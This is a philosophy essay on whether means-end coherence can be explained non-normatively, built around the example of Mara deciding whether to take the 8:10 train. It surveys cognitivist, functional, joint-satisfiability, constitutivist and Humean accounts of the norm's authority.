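Brunero's most serious objection is that people who follow norms on belief will become coherent in the wrong way. Under these norms, someone who notices that her beliefs conflict should give up the one with the least evidence. At eight o'clock Mara has excellent evidence, from introspection, that she hasn't decided to take the train, and excellent evidence that she won't get to her appointment otherwise. So under these norms she should conclude that she won't be there, and stop intending to go.

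If this is how Mara should proceed, people who notice that they are means-end incoherent should nearly always give up their ends. But she can become coherent just as well by deciding to take the train. If her appointment is with a heart surgeon, she should clearly do that. Her choice should depend on whether the appointment is worth the journey, and evidence about what she currently intends doesn't settle that.

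Drawing on Marušić and Schwenkler's theory, one could reply that whether Mara takes the train is up to her, so the evidence can't settle the question in advance. Someone who learns that an action will be difficult need not conclude that she won't do it. She can look for ways to overcome the difficulty, provided the action is worth the effort. Similarly, Mara can treat the fact that she hasn't decided as something to change rather than as evidence about whether she will take the train.

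This explains why Mara can go either way, but it relies on practical reasoning. She decides which belief to keep by asking whether the appointment is worth getting up for, not by consulting the evidence. A cognitivist can still say that norms on belief forbid her combination of attitudes, and that practical considerations only determine how she should get out of it. That claim is narrower than the one cognitivists set out to defend, and they would also need to explain why closure should apply to beliefs about one's own actions when the usual rules about following the evidence do not.

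### Desires as beliefs too

Ratoff (2023), in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*, proposes that desires are beliefs too, that all practical reasoning is reasoning about what is the case, and that every practical norm is a norm on belief. Velleman and other moderate cognitivists instead treat desires as a separate kind of mental state, and Velleman allows that a desire can give someone a practical reason that isn't evidence of anything.

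On this view, when Mara asks what to do, she is trying to work out what she will do. She has a lifetime of evidence that she and other people act to bring about certain things for their own sake, such as their own well-being. She infers that she will act to protect her health, and this belief is her intention to do so. She then asks what is most likely to cause the outcome she predicted, and concludes that she will see the surgeon and take the 8:10 to get there. These beliefs are her intentions to take the means. Ratoff adds that a view of this kind may be implied by a theory now influential in cognitive science, which holds that the mind does nothing but reduce errors in its own predictions.

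The view is attractive for its economy, since if it is right, no practical norms are left for another theory to explain. It also extends means-end reasoning to means that aren't necessary, because an outcome can have a likely cause even when several others were possible. And it leaves less of a gap between believing the conclusion and intending the means, since the conclusion is supposed to be the intention itself.

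But the theory has to count only some evidence about a person's future as a reason for action. A guest may know from experience that he will offend his host, but that is no reason to offend him. Ratoff therefore counts only evidence that a person will pursue something as an end, or as a means to one, and only when she will do so because of that very evidence, in the right kind of way. He argues that this restriction brings the theory close enough to common sense.

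Bad habits seem to be a difficult case for Ratoff's theory. Suppose Mara has stayed in bed on eighteen of the last twenty mornings, simply because she likes being there. That is good evidence that she will pursue the comfort of her bed as an end again today. If the evidence guides her in the right way, it seems to give her a reason to stay, and a stronger one each time she oversleeps. Ratoff could answer that she has other evidence, about how people pursue their health over a lifetime. But then the theory needs an account of which evidence should count for more, and how often people do something is a poor measure of how much reason they have to do it. Likewise, if she usually takes an expensive taxi, that may be the most likely cause of her getting to the surgeon, even when the train would be better.

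Ratoff also assumes that a person who intends to do something believes that she will do it, and leaves others to defend this assumption. So the forgetful cyclist is a problem for him too.

### What makes beliefs answerable to closure and consistency

Even a successful derivation would have norms among its premises. Closure and the ban on inconsistent beliefs are both claims about what rationality requires, and logic alone doesn't supply them. P and "if P, then Q" together entail Q, but they don't entail that anyone should believe Q.

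Closure is false if we apply it to everything a person believes. Mara's beliefs about the timetable imply endless trivial facts about trains, and she would be foolish to fill her mind with them. A more careful version covers only questions that she is considering and has reason to care about. That version still applies to her this morning, but it relies on the idea of a reason, which is normative.

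Closure also fails if believing something means having at least a fixed degree of confidence in it. Suppose Mara believes whatever she is at least 85 percent sure of. She is 90 percent sure that she will be at her appointment, and 90 percent sure that if she is there, she will have taken the train. If the two 10 percent chances of error don't overlap, she may be only 80 percent sure that she will have taken the train. She would then believe both premises but not the conclusion, even though her degrees of confidence are consistent.

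Joseph Raz doubts that people with inconsistent beliefs always have to revise them. A familiar example supports him. An author has checked every statement in her long book and believes each one. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she believes that at least one statement in hers is false. Her beliefs can't all be true. But she doesn't know where the mistake is, and if she gave up a belief at random, she would probably lose a true one. It seems reasonable for her to keep all her beliefs until she finds the mistake.

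Intentions don't seem to allow this. Suppose the author also has three hundred errands and knows she can't do them all before the shops close. She may intend to do as many as she can, but she can't sensibly intend to do each of them while believing she will have to leave one out. The shopper who intended to buy all five kinds of fruit made the same mistake. So the norm on intentions appears stricter than the norm on beliefs that was supposed to explain it. A cognitivist could answer that consistency is strictly required when someone is considering only a few propositions, as Mara is. That may well be true, but it wouldn't explain what is wrong with the three hundred intentions.

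Consistency is usually said to matter for belief because beliefs aim at truth. Smith explains the norm of inference by the same aim, which governs how people form new beliefs from old ones because they can derive truths from truths. If "aim" means only that beliefs tend to be true, then an inconsistent believer is unusual but not at fault, just as Mara was on a purely dispositional account. If it means that beliefs ought to be true, the explanation adds another norm. Velleman looks for an answer in an aim that makes a state a belief, while David Papineau denies that any norms are special to belief.

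## Norms from the function or aim of belief and action

A heart that pumps too little blood is defective, and a doctor can say so without supposing that anyone ought to do anything about it. If beliefs and desires have functions in the same sense, something in Mara may be malfunctioning while she lies in bed. "Working as it should" would then have a descriptive meaning, which the appeal to normal conditions did not give it.

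### What beliefs and desires are for

The best-known account of such functions is the historical one Ruth Millikan developed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), where she calls them proper functions. Roughly, a thing's proper function is the effect of earlier things of its kind that explains why the kind has survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. A heart that has stopped still has this function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. A thing's function can also be something that things of its kind rarely do. The function of sperm cells is to fertilize an egg, though nearly all of them fail to.

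Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, applies this idea to the mind. Each kind of desire has the function of producing actions that lead to a particular result, such as food. Beliefs have the function of helping whichever desires are active to select actions that will satisfy them, rather than producing particular results of their own. They can do this only if they carry information about the environment. This explains direction of fit by biological design. Papineau argues that acquired desires, such as wanting to watch a particular football team, can have functions too, because selection also works on traits that people inherit without genes and on traits that develop within a single lifetime.

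Mara's desire to be at her appointment then has the function of getting her there, and her belief about the train has the function of guiding that desire to the right action. This morning she has both states, but neither is performing its function. The account allows for this because, just as a failing heart is still a heart, a desire that fails to produce its result is still a desire.

The appeal to function is less successful at picking out the right norm. If Mara catches the 8:10 and it breaks down, her desire also fails to produce its result, but she has been perfectly coherent. A defender could instead say that a person is irrational when the mechanism that combines beliefs and desires malfunctions. But natural selection may have produced a mechanism that sometimes leads to incoherence. Suppose Howard, who refuses his injections, still intends to live past fifty. An aversion to having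 his skin pierced presumably helped his ancestors survive, and it may be working in him just as it did in them. Howard would then be means-end incoherent even though nothing in him is malfunctioning.

The appeal to history has a stranger consequence in Donald Davidson's imagined case, where a bolt of lightning happens to produce an exact physical copy of a person. A copy of Mara made this way would have no history of selection, so none of her states would have functions. Millikan accepts that such a creature would have no beliefs. If so, the copy could lie in bed fretting about the train exactly as Mara does, and nothing would be wrong with her. This is hard to believe, since we criticize Mara for how her attitudes fit together now, and her ancestors seem irrelevant to that criticism.

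### Papineau's denial

Papineau explains beliefs and desires by their functions, but he denies that this implies anything about what people ought to do. To say that something has a function is only to report what selection favoured in the past. Selection favoured certain hormones because they make people aggressive when they compete, but it doesn't follow that people ought to be aggressive. One can call functions "norms", but they don't prescribe anything.

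Papineau also denies that beliefs have special norms from any other source. He thinks people often ought to avoid false beliefs, but only because something of moral, personal or aesthetic value depends on it. Doctors, for example, have a moral duty to find out what cures diseases. But he sees nothing wrong with having a false belief about the number of blades of grass on his lawn if nothing of value depends on it. In another example, John has an untreatable cancer but feels well and never takes the test for it. His false belief that he is healthy spares him distress. Papineau says John has done nothing wrong, provided that knowing the truth would make no practical difference to anyone.

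One might object that John's belief is still unjustified. Papineau compares calling the belief unjustified with calling a chess move the best one available, which presupposes that winning is worthwhile. If you don't care about the game and winning would badly upset your opponent, moving your queen may still be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it.

Some philosophers reply that nobody could have beliefs without being guided by a norm of truth. Papineau answers by imagining a community of "schmelievers", whose states track the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as beliefs do, but who recognize no general norm that these states should be true. They would do nothing wrong by ignoring the truth where nothing of value depended on it. He allows that people may have no choice but to match their beliefs to their evidence. But people also can't help blinking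 when something flies at their eyes, and that doesn't mean they ought to blink, especially if they have bet money that they won't.

If Papineau is right, cognitivists can't treat norms on belief as the secure part of their theory. He also holds that merely adopting an end doesn't create a prescription; the end must be valuable. So whether Mara ought to take the train depends on whether she is seeing the surgeon or the swindler. This is a plausible view of her reasons, but it leaves out the fault she shows in both cases. Anyone who accepts Papineau's argument still needs another account of that fault.

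### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

A simpler descriptive fact about Mara is what it would take for her attitudes to succeed. Brunero bases an account of means-end coherence on facts like this in *Instrumental Rationality* (2020). Lee (2025), in *Brunero's Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, explains that Brunero takes belief to aim at truth and intention to aim at the effective control of action. These aims are "job descriptions", or roles that the two attitudes have in a person's psychology, and they don't give anyone a reason to achieve them.

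1. Mara's intention succeeds only if she is at her appointment at nine.
2. Her belief about the means is true only if she won't get there without now intending to take the 8:10.
3. She doesn't now intend to take the 8:10.
4. So if her belief is true, she won't be at her appointment and her intention will fail.
5. And if she does get there, her belief was false.

Either way, one of her attitudes fails. The argument doesn't depend on the most disputed assumption in the cognitivist's derivation, that Mara expects to succeed. So it also applies to the man with the log, who has no idea whether he can lift it.

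In *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023), Fullhart and Martinez turn the same idea into a general definition. They define a psychological profile as a partial description of someone's mental states at a time. A profile is coherent if and only if, in some logically possible world, it correctly describes the person and every attitude it includes is satisfied. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention when the person carries it out. Mara intends to be at her appointment, believes that this requires her to intend now to take the train, and doesn't intend to take it. In any world where that intention and belief are satisfied, she does intend to take the train, so her profile no longer describes her correctly and is therefore incoherent.

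The second condition deals with attitudes that a person lacks. Suppose Mara believes P, and believes that if P then Q, but has no belief about Q. Both of her beliefs could be true, so neither has to fail. Brunero suggests that in such cases the mechanism that forms beliefs is what aims at truth. Fullhart and Martinez object that this mechanism could logically still succeed, since it only has to form the missing belief. On their own definition, Mara is coherent unless she also cares whether Q, that is, wants to believe Q if and only if it is true. If both her beliefs are true, then Q is true, and her desire is satisfied only if she believes Q. The definition therefore doesn't require her to believe every trivial consequence of what she already believes.

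The definition also gives the right result in several other cases. Mara can't be both at her appointment and at home with the plumber, so if she knows this and intends to do both, at least one of her attitudes must fail. The shopper who intends to buy five kinds of fruit, knowing that only four will be on sale, is incoherent for the same reason, although her case was a counterexample to the weaker versions of cognitivism.

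Fullhart and Martinez suggest that to prefer the train to the bus is, at least in part, to believe that the train is better, all things considered. If Mara prefers the train to the bus, the bus to the taxi, and the taxi to the train, then at least one of these beliefs is false, however good each option is. This result depends on the theory of preference. If preferences are dispositions to choose, or feelings that arise from comparing two things at a time, circular preferences need not involve any false belief. "Better" is also a normative word, so an account that defines preferences partly as beliefs about what is better does not describe them in purely non-normative terms.

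Conflicting desires are also a problem for the definition. A guest at a party may want to stay and also want to leave. She can't satisfy both desires, but she isn't incoherent. Fullhart and Martinez answer that she wants to stay in order to have fun and wants to leave in order to be rested, and that in some possible world she gets both. This answer works only if she wants to stay and to leave as means to other things. Akrasia isn't obviously incoherent on this definition either, because Mara's belief that she ought to cancel her appointment could be true while she does nothing. Fullhart and Martinez are inclined to accept that akrasia isn't incoherent. They also mention the alternative that judging that one ought to do something already involves intending to do it.

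### Whether guaranteed failure is irrationality

Attitudes that are bound to fail don't always make a person irrational. In a 1902 letter, Bertrand Russell showed Gottlob Frege that the axioms of Frege's system of logic contradicted one another. They could never all have been true, but it would be harsh to call Frege irrational for having believed them until then. An author who expects to find a mistake in her own book knows that one of her beliefs is false, and she still seems reasonable. Someone who thinks attitudes that are bound to fail are irrational could require that the failure be obvious to the person. That would avoid calling Frege irrational, but it would still count the author as irrational.

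It is also unclear why Mara should mind that one of her attitudes will fail. One of the two possible failures is a false belief about the means, which would be good news for her. If the railway has added an 8:25 train, she is wrong about the timetable but can still get to her appointment. So even though one of her attitudes is guaranteed to fail, nothing she cares about has to go badly.

Brunero explains the apparent force of the norm by what intentions are like, without claiming that Mara has a reason to be coherent. On his view, part of intending an end is feeling pressure to intend the necessary means when someone points out that one hasn't done so. Lee objects that calling someone irrational is a criticism, and that Mara can't dismiss it by saying she has no reason to be coherent. If Brunero's account described only a failure and a feeling of pressure, it would not explain why the criticism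 is fair. Lee explains this instead by the standing that rules of reasoning have in our practice of asking for and giving justifications. But "justification" is a normative term, so someone who wants to start from descriptive facts alone can't use his explanation.

Even so, the joint-success account meets the first two demands better than the accounts based on dispositions or biological function. It yields almost exactly the norm of means-end coherence, and people can plainly have attitudes that can't all succeed. But it doesn't explain the norm's authority.

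### Three forms of constitutivism

Constitutivists try to supply that authority by arguing that some standards apply to us simply because we are agents. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, illustrates the strategy with a ladder. A ladder should have rungs because otherwise nobody could climb it. Someone who then asks why anybody should be able to climb it hasn't understood what a ladder is. Constitutivists hope that questions about why we should act in certain ways end the same way.

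David Velleman's descriptive premise is that behaviour counts as an action when a motive to understand what one is doing regulates it. He infers that self-understanding is the standard of correctness for action, and that reasons are considerations that help an agent make sense of her own behaviour. This gives action a constitutive aim. *The Foundations of Agency* (Leffler 2016) sets out Paul Katsafanas's definition, on which a kind of thing constitutively aims at a goal if every instance of it aims at that goal and doing so is part of what makes it an instance.

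On this view Mara can act without acting correctly, because acting requires only that she have the aim, while acting correctly requires that she achieve it. If she thinks of herself as on her way to see a surgeon, staying in bed makes little sense to her. But bad habits are as much a problem here as they were for Ratoff, because if she seldom gets up, she can easily understand herself as someone who stays in bed. Velleman would reply that she needs an understanding that integrates everything she knows about herself, including her concern for her health. That may favour taking the train in her case, but someone who has always abandoned his plans might understand himself best by abandoning another.

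Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, which means pulling oneself together into a single person who causes what one does. From this descriptive premise she draws the norm that actions should constitute the agent well. She thinks they do so by conforming to the principles of practical reason, including the principle of taking the means to one's ends. She compares an action to a house, which is organized so that it can serve as a habitable shelter and is a good house if it serves that function well.

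Silverstein objects that this leaves no room for bad actions, because behaviour that fails to constitute its agent wouldn't count as an action at all. Korsgaard had criticized Hume's followers for making it impossible to violate the instrumental principle, and her own view seems to have the same fault. She replies that action comes in degrees, so something can be enough of an action for the norm to apply and still be a poor one. Silverstein answers that the norm applies only to actions, so the worse Mara acts, the less it applies to her. It would also follow that nothing could be fully an action and completely bad, in the way that a false belief is fully a belief and completely wrong.

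Smith starts from the idea of an agent rather than an action. In papers published since 2012 he has argued that "agent", like "knife", names a kind defined by its function. An agent has the capacities to know what the world is like and to realize its desires in it, and an ideal agent has these capacities fully and exercises them. Smith means this much to be descriptive. He then claims that what people have reason to do is what their ideal counterparts would want them to do. An ideal agent who desired an end would also desire the means, so Mara falls short of the ideal. She is still an agent, because having a capacity doesn't require exercising it perfectly, so Smith can say that she is exercising hers badly. He also argues that ideal agents would all want to help others exercise these capacities, or at least not to interfere. This claim is much more controversial, since an agent might realize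 its own desires very efficiently by interfering with everyone else.

Silverstein's remarks about functional kinds suggest a difficulty for Smith's inference from ideal agents to reasons. The fact that a good knife cuts well gives nobody a reason to do anything. Even a professional knife-maker has a reason to use steel rather than cotton only if someone needs a knife that cuts. Similarly, arsenic is a very good poison, and Silverstein is not criticizing his wife when he judges that she would make a terrible assassin. Mara may well be a poor specimen of an agent this morning, but we need a further argument to show that this is a criticism of her.

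### Why be an agent?

David Enoch raised the best-known objection to constitutivism in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose constitutivists are right that agents necessarily have a certain aim. Someone could still ask why she should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. As a shmagent, she would still move about, get things done and talk to her friends. She need not care that this wouldn't count as acting in the constitutivist's sense, unless she already has a reason to act in that sense. Constitutivists can't assume she has such a reason, because they are trying to derive reasons from agency.

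Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that agency isn't optional. A chess player can stop to consider whether to keep playing, and doing so isn't a move in the game. But someone who asks whether to be an agent is looking for reasons and trying to decide, which already involves exercising agency. She can ask for a reason only as an agent, so the aim she already has settles what counts as an answer.

This reply does show that Mara isn't choosing between being an agent and being something else. Enoch responds that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. Papineau's example of blinking supports him, since a person can be unable to avoid doing something she has no reason to do. And Mara doesn't have to stop being an agent to stay in bed. On Velleman's view, she keeps the aim of self-understanding while failing to achieve it, much as someone who makes a bad move is still playing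 chess. If agents can't escape the aim but can fail to achieve it, constitutivists must still explain what is wrong with failing.

### From aims to reasons

Silverstein locates the gap more exactly. If someone aims to throw a piece of paper into a bin, she succeeds if it lands in the bin and fails if it lands on the floor. This follows from the meanings of "aim" and "success", but they don't determine whether she has a reason to throw the paper. Velleman recognizes that he needs a standard of correctness as well as one of success. He says that having an aim creates a standard of success, which in turn makes anything that helps or hinders the aim correct or incorrect in relation to it. For example, flipping a switch is correct or incorrect as a means of lighting a room.

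Silverstein argues that this step works only if people already have reason to achieve their aims, or are at least rationally required to take the means to them. That is a normative principle, so constitutivists can't use it to explain where all practical norms come from. The problem is especially serious if we want to explain means-end coherence, because the argument would assume that agents should take the means to their ends in order to show that Mara should.

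He thinks constitutivism can survive if it adds a claim about what reasons are. He proposes that reasons for action just are the considerations that figure in practical reasoning that achieves its aim. Since practical reasoning normally ends in action or intention, it has the same aim as agency. We could then work out what reasons people have from a descriptive account of that aim, without a further principle connecting that aim to reasons.

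Silverstein expects critics to use G. E. Moore's open question argument, according to which one can grant that something has a descriptive property and still sensibly ask whether it is good, or in this case whether it is a reason. He is fairly confident that the objection can be met. One well-known model for a reply is that people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. But chemists had evidence for that identity, and Silverstein's proposal needs support of its own. One test is whether it picks out considerations that we recognize as reasons. If the aim of practical reasoning is self-understanding, Mara's reason to see the surgeon is that going would help her make sense of what she is doing, whereas most people would say that her reason is the state of her heart.

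## Whether coherence has authority over the agent

Suppose someone tells Mara that she is means-end incoherent. She agrees, and asks why she should do anything about it. The theories considered so far either don't answer her question or rely on a norm they were meant to explain. Perhaps the theories have failed, or perhaps coherence has no authority for them to explain.

### The tortoise and the train

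A simple descriptive answer is that Mara wants to be coherent. A puzzle Lewis Carroll published in 1895 suggests this can't be the whole answer. Achilles offers a tortoise two premises: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts this too but still doesn't draw the conclusion. More premises won't help, because the tortoise already has enough of them and just doesn't make the inference.

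The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a practical version of the puzzle. Suppose that Mara never takes the means to any of her ends.

1. She intends to be at her appointment and believes that this requires her to decide now to take the 8:10. She doesn't decide to take it.
2. We give her a second end, which is to be means-end coherent.
3. She sees that, unless she gives up the appointment or changes her mind about the trains, she can achieve this second end only by deciding to take the 8:10.
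4. But she doesn't take the means to her ends, so she still doesn't decide.
5. If we give her a third end, of taking the means to the second, the same thing happens again.

The argument requires that Mara generally fail to act on her desires. If she usually acts on them, a wish to be more coherent might well get her out of bed. But that wish can't explain why she takes means to her ends at all. Functionalists can accept this, since on Stalnaker's definitions a disposition to take the means is part of having a desire.

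Peter Railton uses the regress to answer someone who asks why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. He thinks she is asking whether complying would serve her ends, which shows that she is already committed to instrumental rationality. She can't dismiss this commitment as one more end she happens to have, because the regress shows that it isn't one. Ralph Wedgwood replies that she can think of it as a disposition or capacity instead. She would then avoid the regress and could still ask why she should exercise the capacity. Already having the capacity doesn't answer her question, just as being unable to stop being an agent didn't answer Enoch's.

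James Dreier draws a different conclusion. We can normally give someone a reason to believe something by getting her to accept premises that imply it, but this doesn't work on the tortoise. Likewise, if Mara never took the means to any end, it would be useless to tell her that the surgeon could save her life. He infers that people must accept instrumental rationality to be receptive to reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. But what a person needs to respond to reasons doesn't settle what her reasons are. Evidence that the 8:10 is running can be a reason to believe that it is, even for someone who never draws inferences. Similarly, the state of Mara's heart could be a reason to see the surgeon even if she couldn't respond to it.

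Adding norms instead of desires may not help either. Korsgaard imagines a realist telling Mara that it is simply a fact that she ought to be coherent. Mara can ask why she ought to apply that fact to what she does. If the realist cites a second fact, that she ought to apply the first, she can ask the same question again. Realists can reply that anyone who asks why she should do what she ought to do hasn't understood "ought". This is a good reply if it is a fact that Mara ought to be coherent, but it doesn't show that it is one.

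### Evil ends and wide scope

If coherence has authority, then presumably people ought to be coherent. Suppose Jo intends to commit a murder and believes that doing so requires using a cleaver. The narrow-scope version of the norm leads to bootstrapping, because it implies that Jo ought to intend to use a cleaver simply because Jo has that intention and belief. The wide-scope version avoids this result, since Jo can satisfy it by giving up the intention to murder.

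The main difficulty is that Jo may be unable to give up the intention to murder. Suppose Jo can change neither that intention nor the belief about the cleaver.

1. Jo ought to give up the intention to murder, revise the belief or intend to use a cleaver.
2. Jo can do only the last of these.
3. If a person ought to do something, she ought to do whatever is necessary for it.
4. So Jo ought to intend to use a cleaver.

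The third premise is plausible but disputed. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which he can do only if he accepts the invitation. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review. Many people conclude that he ought not to accept, although accepting is necessary for something he ought to do. Kiesewetter replies that Procrastinate then cannot do everything he ought to do, since he ought to accept and write the review but also ought to decline. He thinks it may be better to say that Procrastinate ought to accept and then write the review.

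The wide-scope norm may have implausible results even if Jo can change. If a reason to do something is also some reason to take any sufficient means to it, then a reason to be coherent gives Jo some reason to intend to use a cleaver, since that would restore coherence. One can deny that reasons always carry over to sufficient means. A hungry man has a reason to stop his hunger pangs, and killing himself would stop them, but he seems to have no reason to kill himself. Raz and Mark Schroeder suggest that he does have such a reason, and that mentioning it sounds absurd only because other reasons vastly outweigh it. If they are right, the wide-scope norm gives Jo a very weak reason instead of a duty, which is less alarming, but it still seems wrong that intending a murder could create any reason to use a cleaver.

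Some norms may not have wide scope. In *State or process requirements?*, Kolodny (2007) distinguishes requirements on the state a person is in from requirements on how she revises her attitudes, and defends his claim that some of the second kind have narrow scope. Suppose Mara believes that she ought to cancel her appointment but doesn't intend to. She can reason from this belief to an intention to cancel, but it would be strange for her to drop the belief because she lacks the intention. If norms like this one also gave people reasons, bootstrapping would return. Means-end coherence is different because Mara could sensibly restore it in more than one way.

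### What would count in favour of coherence

Even if the wide-scope norm avoids bootstrapping, we can ask what reason there is to comply with it. Niko Kolodny asked this in 2005 and doubted that there is always a reason to be coherent as such.

Even if coherent people do better in the long run, that need not give Mara a reason to be coherent this morning. It also isn't clear that they do better. Mara can become coherent by giving up her appointment with the surgeon just as easily as by taking the train, so a disposition to be coherent might lead her away from what she has reason to do as often as towards it.

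A reason to be coherent would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together. Reasons for a belief usually show that it is likely to be true, while reasons for an intention show that there is something good or desirable about acting on it. It is hard to see what single consideration could count against the combination of intending to be at the appointment, believing that this requires intending to take the train, and not intending to take it. Daoust (2020) points out that philosophers like Broome are convinced that people ought to satisfy formal requirements such as consistency of belief, but can't find a satisfactory argument for this.

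Jonathan Way suggests that incoherence is wasteful. While Mara intends to be at her appointment, she keeps checking the clock and looking for ways to get there, and this effort is pointless if she won't decide to take the train. This waste is real, but it seems too minor to explain the criticism. It would be odd to tell the man on the burning windowsill that his mistake was wasting mental effort.

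Michael Bratman thinks we have an intrinsic reason to govern our own lives, and that being coherent is part of doing so. When Mara intends to be at her appointment but won't decide on the only means of getting there, she isn't governing herself in this matter. So, on his view, she has a reason to be coherent this morning, not just a reason to be a coherent sort of person.

Korsgaard's related argument applies less easily to individual cases. She claims that someone who always let timidity, idleness or depression stop her would never really will an end, and so would not exist as an agent. But Mara can stay in bed one morning and still be an agent. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay compares this to the advice to brush one's teeth, which a person can reasonably ignore now and then. He also asks why it would be unreasonable to choose not to exist as an agent in Korsgaard's sense, since Buddhists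 and existentialists reject the idea of a self behind a person's actions.

Bratman's proposal is the most promising of these, but it has trouble explaining why coherence is a strict requirement. If self-governance gives Mara only a reason to be coherent, other reasons could outweigh it, yet she seems to violate a requirement whenever she is incoherent. The proposal also assumes a reason to govern oneself. A descriptive theory could perhaps explain what self-governance is, for instance by describing how plans control later choices, but that would not show that anyone has reason to govern herself. So if Bratman is right, coherence has real authority, and a purely descriptive theory has failed to ground it.

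Alex Worsnip argues that coherence gives people reasons to deliberate in certain ways. Mara has reason to treat the incoherent combination as off-limits when she considers what to do, because it is fitting to deliberate this way. Worsnip therefore doesn't have to find one reason that counts both for beliefs and for intentions. But "fitting" is a normative term, so someone who wants a descriptive explanation would have to explain fittingness descriptively too.

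### Authority that is only apparent

Kolodny thinks coherence has no authority but appears to have it. According to his Transparency Account, when we tell Mara she is irrational, we are pointing out something she already thinks she has reason to do.

1. Mara can tell that her attitudes conflict, and that she has reason to change at least one of them.
2. So she ought to form a view about which one to change.
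3. Suppose she concludes that she has decisive reason to see the surgeon, and therefore to take the train.
4. The pressure she feels to decide on the train is the apparent force of this reason.

If Mara instead thinks the appointment is a waste of time, she will feel pressure to give it up. She could be mistaken about her reasons in either case, which is why Kolodny says the authority is only apparent.

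The account fits Mara well if she has views about what matters, but it fits less well when someone becomes coherent against her own judgement. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes she can do so only by poisoning the office coffee, but hasn't decided to poison it. She knows she ought to give up the murder. If she decides to poison the coffee, she acts against what she takes to be her reasons but becomes means-end coherent. She seems to satisfy some requirement by becoming coherent, and it can't be a requirement to follow her own judgement. Bridges argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that Kolodny's account doesn't explain why rationality appears normative.

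If Kolodny is right that coherence has no authority, a descriptive theory need only explain why it seems to have some. Mara's beliefs about her reasons are psychological facts, so they can be part of a causal explanation of the pressure she feels. But they are beliefs about what she ought to do, so a descriptive theory would also have to explain what they are about. Kolodny thinks that reasons have real authority, and denying that coherence has authority doesn't explain why reasons do.

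### A sign of poor functioning

Joseph Raz offers another way to deny that Mara has a reason to be coherent. On his view, her incoherence shows that her rational capacities aren't working well, much as misreading a sign in good light would show that her eyesight isn't. Rational capacities that work well are valuable because they tend to lead people to do what they have reason to do. It doesn't follow that their working well is valuable in every case. If someone firmly intends to kill his boss, nothing is gained by his being good at finding the means.

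In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan reports that Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth, but that his objections turned out to be special cases of Kolodny's and Broome's wider doubts about coherence. Sylvan thinks that instrumental rationality has special problems too. Someone who knocks before entering a friend's room may think that knocking is simply what respecting the friend's privacy consists in, rather than a means of bringing it about that the friend has privacy. Sylvan would explain why her intention is rational by appealing to the value that she acts for, and proposes similar explanations for cases that philosophers usually describe in terms of means and ends.

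Sylvan also distinguishes means from preconditions. Going to the park puts a person in a position to fly a kite but isn't a means of flying it. Mara's train journey might then be a precondition of her appointment rather than a means to it. This may describe her thinking better, but it doesn't remove the conflict. She would still intend to be somewhere, believe that this required another intention, and lack that intention.

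Raz's view makes a descriptive theory's task easier, since the theory would need only a standard of good functioning, not a reason to meet it on every occasion. But biological function doesn't supply the right standard, as Howard's case showed, and Raz's own standard refers to reasons, so a descriptive theory can't simply adopt it. It is also unclear whether an evaluation is enough, because when we tell the man on the windowsill that he is being irrational, we are urging him to do something, and he would normally feel some pressure to do it. According to a review of Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality*, he complains that it is obscure what it means to say that rationality requires something if we need have no reason to comply.

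### Hubin's king

Hubin and Finlay, both in the Humean tradition, challenge the demand for authority more directly. Opponents of this tradition argue that the instrumental norm can't depend on a desire, because it applies to people whatever they desire. They conclude that Humeans have already accepted one command of pure reason and have no principled reason to rule out others, such as moral ones. Hubin replies that the norm doesn't need a ground of this kind, and Finlay replies that there is no such norm.

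Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, starts with a king from Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*. The king forbids the prince to yawn. When the prince says he can't help it, the king commands him to yawn, and when the prince is then too frightened to yawn, the king commands him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks him to command a sunset, the king looks in an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight. Nobody disobeys this king, but he exercises no authority, because he fits his commands to what will happen anyway.

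Critics say that, on a Humean theory of rationality, people should pursue whatever they are already pursuing. Hubin agrees that this is true of theories that define preferences by choices. He imagines Arnold, who pays a dollar to enter a Jacuzzi, another to move to the sauna, another to enter the swimming pool and a fourth to return to the Jacuzzi. Arnold pays to go in a circle, like the victim of a money pump, but he is just enjoying a spa. If preferences were nothing but choices, we would have to interpret the victim as charitably as Arnold, and nobody could fail to maximize her own utility.

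A Humean can avoid this by distinguishing what people value from what they do. Hubin's example is Amelia, who most wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace, believing that this will eventually make her mother less overbearing, but only standing up to her mother would work. Her own values therefore give her reason to act differently. If pursuing a healthy relationship took all her effort and had no chance of success, her other ends would even give her reason to give up that ultimate end.

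Hubin thinks that the charge of triviality hides a deeper worry about where reasons come from. Three claims together imply that nobody has a reason to do anything:

- Practical reason supports something only if it serves one of the agent's ends.
- An end can't pass on reasons unless there is a reason for the end.
- There are no reasons for or against ultimate ends in themselves.

Hubin rejects the second claim by analogy with law. A regulation is legally valid if officials made it in accordance with a more basic law, and so on back to some fundamental rule. Hans Kelsen thought that lawyers must presuppose that this fundamental rule is valid too. H. L. A. Hart replied that people accept the rule as the test of validity for other rules, and that it is itself neither valid nor invalid, just as the standard metre bar in Paris was the test for measurements in metres but was not itself correct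 or incorrect.

In the same way, Amelia's ultimate values are facts about her and are neither rational nor irrational in themselves. For an action to be rationally advisable for her is simply for it to be properly related to those values. Hubin concedes that the comparison with law is imperfect, because people use the word "reason" in many ways. He wants to explain only the use in which we judge someone's actions from the standpoint of her own values.

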